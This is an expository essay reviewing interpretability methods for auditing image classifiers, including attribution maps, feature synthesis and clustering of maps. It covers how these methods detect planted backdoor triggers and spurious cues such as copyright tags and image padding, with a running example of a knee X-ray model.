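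Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, argue that this dependence on a dataset helps explain why interpretability tools have found so few unknown faults. To compare tools that need a dataset with tools that don't, they planted 12 backdoor triggers in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

| Type of trigger | Share of training images altered or relabelled | How often the trigger produces the chosen answer |
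|---|---|---|
| Small picture pasted into the photograph | 1 in 3,000 | 92–98% |
| Visual style applied to the whole photograph | 1 in 3,000 | 82–100% |
| Everyday object already in the photograph | 1 in 1,500 | 31–43% |

There were four triggers of each type. Half of the pasted pictures and half of the styles worked only in photographs of one class, so an investigator would need a photograph that combined the trigger with the right class.

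Casper and colleagues first tested attribution methods under favorable conditions, using 100 photographs that each contained a pasted trigger. They computed maps with 16 methods for two networks, the ResNet-50 and a VGG-19, and measured the pixel-by-pixel correlation between each map and a mask that was 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere. For comparison, they did the same with an edge detector.

Only occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and records how the output changes, consistently beat the edge detector. Five other methods, including LIME and the input gradient, did somewhat better than the edge detector on average, but the remaining ten, including Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, did not. Occlusion may have done well partly because the triggers were compact, since it is known to work poorly on very small features, very large features and sets of features.

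Correlation with the whole mask is a strict measure. The pasted picture covers a share $m$ of about 8% of the photograph. If a map highlights only a fraction $f$ of the picture and nothing else, its correlation with the mask is

$$r=\sqrt{\frac{f(1-m)}{1-fm}}$$

This gives 0.48 for a map that highlights exactly a quarter of the picture, although a person would see at once where to look. Maps with both positive and negative scores on the trigger also do badly, because the scores partly cancel out.

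Denain and Steinhardt read an earlier version of these results more favourably, as evidence that most of the methods could roughly locate the trigger. Both readings can be right, because a map can highlight roughly the right place and still be no more useful than an edge filter, as Clark and colleagues also found with their watermarks.

### Generating images from the model

The alternative is to generate an image that shows what the model responds to. In the simplest version, the investigator chooses a class $c$, starts from random pixels, and repeatedly changes them to increase the class score:

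$$x^*=\arg\max_x\,\big[S_c(x)-\lambda R(x)\big]$$

Here $R(x)$ is a penalty for images that look like noise, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Other versions optimise a small patch so that it produces the chosen answer wherever it appears in a photograph, or use an image generator to keep the result close to real objects. These methods don't depend on how often the cue occurs in the investigator's images, or whether it occurs there at all, but the model has to respond to it strongly enough for the search to find it.

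Casper and colleagues tested seven existing methods and two of their own. Each of the 1,000 people they recruited saw either ten images per trigger from one method or the images from all nine methods together. Participants then picked the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time.

No single method led people to average 50% correct answers. Even a score of 50% would mean that only 43% had recognised the trigger, assuming that they all answered correctly and everyone else guessed at random. People did best when shown the images from all nine methods, but the margin was not statistically significant. No method was successful for the style triggers. This matters to an investigator worried about scanner type, because a scanner, like a style trigger, affects the whole image.

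One of the new methods searches a library of 265,457 natural images for those that the network processes in a similar way to the generated patches. This makes the results easier to recognise, but it also makes the method partly dependent on a dataset again. Even when the researchers added the four pasted triggers to the library, the method ranked the correct trigger among its top ten images in only two of the four cases.

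### A lopsided comparison

Casper and colleagues conclude that image generation does "more with less" than attribution. Image generation does need less data, because it can work without any image that contains the trigger. But it's unclear whether it reveals more, because they scored attribution by correlation and the generated images by how well people identified the trigger from them. They didn't ask people to identify triggers from attribution maps. If they had, many participants could probably have spotted a pasted picture just by looking at the photograph under the map.

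The multiple-choice test was also much easier than open discovery. The participants knew there was a trigger, and the correct answer was always on the list. Casper and colleagues suspect that some methods got credit for useless images, because a pattern of noise can by chance resemble the correct option more than the others. Casper and colleagues had also generated the images for the right class. An investigator who didn't know the class would have to look at ten images for each of 1,000 classes, or 10,000 in all. The engineer with the knee model would need only 50 images for the model's five grades.

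Planted triggers may also be easier to find than accidental cues, because models tend to learn them unusually strongly. For this, Casper and colleagues cite Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, who in fact make it an assumption. They measure a feature's strength by how much the model's output on images with that feature changes when one more training image contains it:

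$$s(k)=g(k+1)-g(k)$$

Here $g(k)$ is the average output after training on $k$ images with the feature. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that a backdoor trigger is the strongest feature in the data, reasoning that any stronger feature would make a better trigger. A detection algorithm built on this assumption worked well against standard attacks, which is indirect evidence for the assumption. They also argue that without some such assumption, nothing distinguishes a trigger from a natural feature.

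The everyday objects in the 2023 experiment produced the chosen answer less than half of the time, far below the 85% that Adebayo and colleagues required before calling a model contaminated. If people can find these triggers, the unusual strength of planted cues can't be the whole explanation.

### Naming the trigger without a list

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a later contest on the same network that came closer to open discovery. One entry beat the earlier record of 49% on the multiple-choice test. The network also contained four further triggers that the organisers had kept secret. All four were everyday objects, and entrants could guess them by any means but had no options to choose from.

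Two of the five entries named all four objects, two named three, and one named a single object. These 15 correct answers out of 20 are strong evidence that an investigator can discover a cue without an image that contains it. But the entrants were specialists who knew that each trigger existed and was an object, and they apparently also knew which class it produced.

Both entries that found all four compared the network with a clean one. This filters out features that any good model would use for the class, which otherwise tend to hide the trigger. Another team found that maximising the class score alone favoured these ordinary features over subtler ones. The engineer has no clean copy of the hospital's model, so her generated images might show mostly knees.

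One of the two successful entries, *TextCAVs* (Nicolson, Gal and Noble, 2024), didn't generate images. It adapts TCAV so that the investigator can test a concept by typing its name instead of collecting example images. It uses CLIP, a model that represents words and pictures in a shared space, and learns a linear function that translates this representation into the activations of the model under inspection. The translated phrase replaces the direction that TCAV would otherwise learn from example images, and the rest of TCAV's calculation is unchanged. If the activations come from the layer just before the output, the gradient is the same for every image, so the investigator can rank thousands of phrases without giving the model any images.

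Nicolson and colleagues also tried this on chest X-rays. They removed training cases so that every remaining patient with atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, also had a medical device such as a tube or pacemaker. They then ranked 5,000 sentences from radiologists' reports by their effect on the atelectasis score. Of the top 50 sentences, 44 concerned devices, compared with 13 for a model trained on the full data. Only two of the 50 related to atelectasis itself. Someone who had never thought about devices would probably notice how often they appear in the list.

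However, the method depends on the list of phrases. Radiologists routinely describe tubes and pacemakers but have little reason to mention a printed hospital tag, so a search of their reports could easily miss it. The 13 sentences from the ordinary model also show that a few mentions of devices would not be enough to indicate a spurious cue.

### Letting other models do the search

Newer systems generate more realistic images and describe the results in words. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) searches for a text prompt that makes an image generator produce pictures the classifier strongly assigns to a class. A language model then reads captions of 50 such pictures and writes a report on the classifier's possible biases. The researchers tested these reports on two classifiers that distinguished younger from older faces, one trained on balanced data and one on data in which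 gender predicted age. People rated the reports on the biased classifier at 4.1 to 4.2 out of 5, but the researchers had told them about the bias, so they were judging whether the reports confirmed a bias they already knew about.

*UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) needs only the classifier's output probabilities. Language models repeatedly rewrite an image generator's prompt to raise the classifier's score, which can take just over four hours per class. On a well-known set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, the search produced "branch" for landbirds and "water" for waterbirds, but it had to start with the hint that the pictures showed birds. Image generators also tend to draw waterbirds on water, so "water" might come up even for a classifier that ignores the background. Running the same search on such a classifier would test this.

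*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that proposes a cue a model may rely on, generates and edits images to test it, and starts again if its explanation fails to predict the model's scores on new images. Li and colleagues built 130 models that relied on a chosen attribute by lowering an object detector's score whenever that attribute was missing. The agent's explanations predicted these models' behaviour better than explanations from similar systems that didn't check their conclusions.

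In a smaller test, the agent identified both attributes in four of five models that required two at once. When either of two attributes was enough, it found both in only one of five models, probably because it stopped after finding the first. The developers in Müller's review also tended to stop after finding one. The agent also suggested undocumented cues in widely used models, such as a pedestrian detector's reliance on crosswalks.

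Li and colleagues acknowledge that the agent depends on the quality of the generated images and on its language model's priors. The agent did worse on models with unusual demographic preferences than on those with familiar ones. A language model's training data probably includes discussion of hospital tags, so the agent might well test for one in the knee model if the image generator could draw convincing X-rays. It is less likely to test for a cue that nobody has written about.

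## Pooling attribution maps across a dataset to find recurring cues

Unlike a language model's guesses, an attribution map can point to something nobody has written about, but a person can inspect only a limited number of maps. A computer can compare thousands of them and show the engineer only the patterns that recur. This is the best case for attribution as a method of discovery, and it has revealed at least one cue that nobody had suspected.

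### The tag on the horse photographs

The simplest way to pool maps is to average them. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) did this with PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. It compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that feeds a summary of an image's local features to a linear model. The two recognised horses almost equally well, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

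Layer-wise relevance propagation produced very different maps for the two classifiers. The network's maps highlighted the horse. The Fisher vector classifier's map of one photograph highlighted the bottom left corner, where the researchers found a copyright tag. The average map for a sample of horse photographs was bright in the same corner, so the pattern was not limited to that photograph.

Lapuschkin and colleagues later found such tags on about 20% of the horse photographs. When they cut the tag out of one photograph, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier labelled the picture "horse". These edits are better evidence that the classifier relied on the tag than the bright corner in the attribution map is, because attribution methods can highlight a watermark that has no effect on a model's output.

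Researchers had used the benchmark for almost a decade without noticing the tags. The discovery began when people looked at individual maps, and averaging the maps only confirmed that the pattern was general.

Averaging would be a poor way to find a rarer cue. A tag on 1% of the photographs is only a hundredth as bright in the average map as in its own, and a tag that changes position is fainter still. Bach and colleagues also tried a summary that doesn't depend on position. They divided the average relevance per pixel outside the object's outline by the average inside it. An engineer could calculate this ratio from an outline of the knee joint without knowing what might be wrong. For the Fisher vector classifier, the researchers single out boats and aeroplanes as classes whose ratios were especially high because the classifier relied on water and sky. They don't mention horses among the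 high classes.

### Sorting the maps into groups

Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced spectral relevance analysis in 2019. It sorts attribution maps into groups so that averaging doesn't hide an unusual minority. They applied it to one class at a time.

They first computed a map for every image in the class and shrank each map to a grid of 20 by 20 cells by adding up the relevance in each cell. Then they linked each map to the $k$ maps most similar to it, where $k$ is the logarithm of the number of images. In the resulting graph, $w_{ij}$ is 1 if maps $i$ and $j$ are linked and 0 otherwise.

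The groups come from the graph's Laplacian matrix, $L = D - W$, where $W$ contains the links and $D$ has the number of links of each map on its diagonal. For any list of numbers $v$, with one number per map,

$$v^\top L v = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}(v_i - v_j)^2$$

This is zero only if all linked maps have the same number. If the maps fall into three groups with no links between them, each group can have its own number, and $L$ has exactly three zero eigenvalues. Real groups usually have a few links between them, so the user looks for several eigenvalues close to zero followed by a jump. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised version of $L$, which makes classes of different sizes comparable. A standard clustering algorithm then assigns each map to a group, and a person looks at examples from each group.

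The analysis sorted the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps into four groups. One group highlighted the horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and other riding competition equipment. The other two highlighted the tag, one in portrait-format photographs and one in landscape-format photographs.

Lapuschkin and colleagues, most of whom had worked on the 2015 paper, already knew about the tag when they ran this analysis. The horse result is therefore a check that the method can recover a known cue. It is a fairly good check because the eigenvalues also indicated where to look. When the researchers ranked the 20 classes by how clearly their maps separated into groups, horses came first for this classifier. An engineer who didn't know about the tag would have started with the right class by working down the list.

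This result required attribution. When the researchers clustered the photographs themselves, the horses formed a single group, as did the neural network's attribution maps for the horses. This is also some evidence that the tag groups reflected what the Fisher vector classifier had learned and not just the tag's prominence, although the researchers used different propagation rules for the two classifiers.

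### A cue that manual inspection had missed

The aeroplane class provides better evidence of discovery. The neural network accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded each photograph by repeating the pixels along its edge. For an aeroplane in flight, this usually produced smooth blue strips. The network's attribution maps for aeroplanes separated into unusually distinct groups, and one small group was bright along the top and bottom borders. The researchers had inspected maps from all 20 classes by hand without noticing this pattern.

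They then tested whether the padding affected the predictions. On the aeroplane photographs, every alternative they tried, including mirrored edges, cropping and random colours, lowered the average aeroplane score. Random noise lowered it most. On photographs without aeroplanes, sky-blue padding raised the score. The effect was larger for wide photographs, which are padded at the top and bottom, than for upright ones, which are padded at the sides.

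Nobody had suspected that the padding was a cue until the grouped maps pointed to it, and a separate experiment confirmed that the network used it. The network didn't depend heavily on the padding, so the analysis picked up a fairly minor influence.

The people reading the maps could interpret a bright strip along the border because they had built the network and knew how they had padded the images. An engineer who received the finished network might have taken the strip for sky or for a quirk of the attribution method.

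The experiment can't show how often the analysis misses a cue, but the analysis nearly missed at least one. The Fisher vector classifier also relied on plain background at the top of aeroplane photographs, and this was less apparent in the eigenvalues. Lapuschkin and colleagues saw it in a two-dimensional plot of the maps, and the 2015 study had already reported that the classifier used the sky.

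### Starting from an attribute

A group of similar maps still has to be interpreted. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) makes this easier by testing only whether a model uses image features related to a chosen attribute, such as the patient's sex. Its method, OSCAR, which was mentioned earlier, compares three models: the audited one, one trained on balanced data, and one trained to predict the attribute.

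They divide every attribution map into the same regions and rank the regions from most to least important. The median rank of each region across the test images gives one profile per model: $R_{\text{audit}}$, $R_{\text{attr}}$ and $R_{\text{bal}}$. The first two would probably be similar even without a shortcut, because all three models look at the part of the image where the face or the lungs are. The researchers therefore fit a straight line that predicts each of the first two profiles from $R_{\text{bal}}$, and correlate what is left over:

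$$\rho = \mathrm{corr}\big(e_{\text{audit}},\, e_{\text{attr}}\big)$$

A high value means that where the audited model differs from the balanced one, its attributions tend to fall in the same regions as those of the model that predicts sex.

In the first experiment, the task was to recognise blond hair in pictures of faces. The audited model's training data contained 4,975 blond women and 4,975 men who weren't blond, but only 25 blond men and 25 women who weren't blond. The second experiment used chest X-rays with the same imbalance between sex and pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. The third used brain scans of people with and without Alzheimer's disease. The correlation was 0.85 to 0.97 for faces, 0.76 to 0.92 for chest X-rays and 0.89 for brain scans.

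High correlations alone would prove little, but the researchers also trained models on data with more exceptions. As the exceptions rose to 40% of the training images, the correlation fell to around zero for the X-rays and became negative for the faces.

The significance test is less convincing. It shuffles the regions and counts how often the correlation is as strong as the real one. Neighbouring regions tend to have similar ranks, especially in Grad-CAM's coarse maps. Shuffling destroys this similarity, so the test probably makes a chance correlation look more significant than it is.

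OSCAR needs a label for the attribute on every image, enough data to train a balanced model, and images that line up with each other. With those labels, an auditor could discover the problem without any maps by comparing accuracy across groups. For one of the face models, accuracy was only 20.8% in the worst of the four combinations of hair colour and sex. The maps add where in the image the problem lies. When Achara and colleagues turned down the regions that OSCAR had identified and turned up those related to the task, accuracy in the worst group rose to 74.8%, whereas the same adjustments in shuffled positions left it at about 21%. On chest X-rays, the procedure raised worst-group accuracy from 25.9% to 30.3% for one network and slightly lowered it for another. The researchers suggest that it works less well there because the fluid isn't always in the same place.

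OSCAR therefore confirms a suspicion about an attribute, but it can also reveal a cue the auditor hasn't thought of. Suppose the engineer's X-rays come from several hospitals and the files record which one. She could choose "hospital" as the attribute without having thought of printed tags. A model trained to predict the hospital would probably look at the tags, and if the audited model did too, the corner of the image would stand out. She could repeat this for every column in the metadata, a much shorter list than everything that might be wrong with an X-ray. She would still miss any cue unrelated to the metadata.

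### Cues that move between images

OSCAR produces one profile for the whole dataset, so it can miss a cue whose position varies between images. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* compares the same three models separately for each image. Each region $i$ contributes $c_i = z_{1,i}\,z_{2,i}$ to the correlation, where the two factors are the standardised residuals for the audited model and the attribute model. The positive contributions form a "shortcut map". A separate "task map" shows the regions that the audited model shares with the balanced one after accounting for the attribute model.

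They then put all the maps into a large table $V$, with one row per image, and approximate it as a product of two smaller tables without negative numbers:

$$V \approx WH$$

Each row of $H$ is a recurring pattern, and $W$ gives how strongly each image shows each pattern. The main experiments use eight patterns, and an image can show several.

In one group of face images, nine of the ten most typical pictures showed men, eight showed people with blond hair, and the model got nine of the ten wrong. Anyone who saw them together would probably work out what the model had learned.

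To test whether the groups help an auditor more generally, the researchers calculated each pattern's error rate on half of the test images. They used these rates to rank the images in the other half and checked how many of the model's errors were in the top 20%. Picking 20% of the images at random would find about 20% of the errors.

An auditor who knows the attribute can more simply inspect images from the combination of label and attribute where the model does worst. The test sets contain four combinations of equal size. If the accuracy gap between the best and worst combinations is $G$ and the overall error rate is $\bar{e}$, the worst combination contains at least $G/(4\bar{e})$ of all errors. Drawing the whole 20% sample from it would find at least $0.8\,G/(4\bar{e})$ of all errors on average. The table compares this minimum, calculated from the published averages, with the results for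 the shortcut groups.

| Dataset and attribute | Vision transformer, shortcut groups | Vision transformer, worst combination | ResNet-50, shortcut groups | ResNet-50, worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, sex | 63.5% | at least 37% | 59.3% | at least 42% |
| Chest X-rays, sex | 57.1% | at least 37% | 40.2% | at least 35% |
| Birds, background | 48.1% | at least 45% | 73.8% | at least 44% |
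| Lymph node tissue, hospital | 43.4% | at least 49% | 46.2% | at least 52% |
| Skin lesions, image source | 40.2% | at least 32% | 31.5% | at least 25% |

The shortcut groups always beat random selection, but for lymph node tissue the simpler method would have found more errors. Its figures are minimums, so it may also have found more in some of the other cases. An advantage of the shortcut groups is that they can be used to rank new images without knowing their correct labels or attributes.

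The product $c_i$ is positive when both models rank a region higher than expected and when both rank it lower, so a bright area on a shortcut map may be one that neither model relies on much. When the researchers used maps for whole groups to cover the shortcut regions in chest X-rays, the accuracy gap for ResNet-50 shrank by 5.9 percentage points, compared with 5.7 points when they covered random regions. With maps for individual images, the gap shrank by 11.8 points, compared with 2.1 for random regions.

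Like OSCAR, the method tests one attribute at a time, and someone has to choose that attribute. The researchers suggest using other tools to find groups of images on which the model fails, and then testing the attributes that these groups suggest. Most of the discovery would therefore happen before anyone computes a shortcut map.

### From a prediction back to the training images

None of these methods can highlight a cue that is absent from all the images under inspection. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, avoid this by computing maps of the training images instead. They first look for training images that affected a given prediction, using the similarity

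$$S = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta \ell_{\text{test}},\; \nabla_\theta \ell_{\text{train}}\big)$$

Here $\ell_{\text{test}}$ and $\ell_{\text{train}}$ are the model's errors on the two images, and $\theta$ are its parameters. If the two gradients point in the same direction, a training step that reduces one error also reduces the other. The gradient of $S$ with respect to the pixels of the training image shows which parts of that image affect the similarity. Pezeshkpour and colleagues had earlier done something similar with words.

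In their main demonstration, Bacha and George trained a network to distinguish sheep from cows and put a red square in the bottom right corner of the training images of sheep. On the test images, which had no square, the network often mistook sheep for cows. For one of these mistakes, Grad-CAM mostly highlighted the sheep, which gave no hint of the cause. The most influential training image was a sheep with a red square, and its map highlighted the square.

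This procedure does not require anyone to guess the cue, its position or any attribute. An engineer could start from an X-ray that the model got wrong and see tags in the training images, even if that X-ray had none. But she would need the training images, which a hospital may be unable to share.

There is still little evidence that pooling works for unknown cues. The sheep example is a single illustration by people who knew about the square. In a larger test, Bacha and George trained on images of dogs, ships and automobiles, and varied the share of dog images with a coloured patch from 0 to 100%. As that share rose, a larger proportion of the strongest attribution fell inside the patch. But they measured this at a position they already knew, and the test images were ships with the patch added, so the experiment didn't test the case where the cue is missing.

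They also checked that the maps mark pixels that matter. They kept only the top 10% of a training image's pixels, replaced the rest with the average colour, and trained the network for one more step on the result. This reduced the error on the test image by 0.156 on average, compared with 0.083 for a random 10% of the pixels. The maps are clearly better than chance, but we don't know whether a person looking at them would notice an unexpected cue.

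### Cues that pooling is likely to miss

Rare cues are a problem for any method that looks for groups. Spectral relevance analysis links each map to at least $k$ others, so a group of $k$ or fewer maps always has links to maps outside it and can't be fully separate. With 300 images in a class, $k$ is about 6, so a separate group needs at least 7 images, or 2.3% of the class. With 50,000 images, $k$ is about 11, and 12 images could be enough. A cue in 1 of every 3,000 images would appear about 17 times in a class that large, so very large datasets make rare cues easier to find in principle.

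The maps in the group must also be more similar to each other than to the rest. Suppose that each of the 400 cells in a shrunken map varies independently with standard deviation $\sigma$. The squared distance between two ordinary maps is then about $800\sigma^2$, and typically varies by about $57\sigma^2$. A small tag that raises one cell by $3\sigma$ adds only $9\sigma^2$ to the squared distance between a tagged and an untagged image, too little to separate them. A tag that raises the cell by $20\sigma$ adds $400\sigma^2$, and the tagged images would form a clear group. Pooling should therefore work best for cues that dominate the maps they appear in.

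Clustering can also miss a very common cue. If every X-ray of grade 2 arthritis had the same tag in the same corner, all the maps for that grade would look alike and clustering would have nothing to separate. The average map would show the tag clearly, so it makes sense to look at both the average and the clusters.

A cue's position also affects whether grouping the maps reveals it. The horse tag ended up in two groups because it appeared in different places in upright and wide photographs. If it had appeared in 20 different places, each group would have been a tenth as large, and some might have been too small to notice. Grouping pieces of images by appearance, as ACE does, would avoid this problem for the cues it isolates.

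Some cues have no specific location in the image. For example, the hospitals that supplied the lymph node tissue used different stains and scanners, which affect the whole slide. In the study that developed the shortcut groups, turning down particular regions did not reliably narrow the accuracy gap for these slides or for the skin lesions. A group of maps may still form around such a cue, but the maps would not show an auditor what it is.

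Spurious cues are hardest to recognise when they look like part of the task. Lapuschkin and colleagues considered hurdles an unintended feature for recognising horses but accepted a group of maps that highlighted the horse and its rider. Pooling can't settle whether highlighting along the edge of a bone reflects arthritis or one hospital's scanner, because the computer would group the maps the same way in either case. An auditor might even find the spurious cue more convincing after seeing it in thousands of maps, since she would expect a real sign of disease to recur too.
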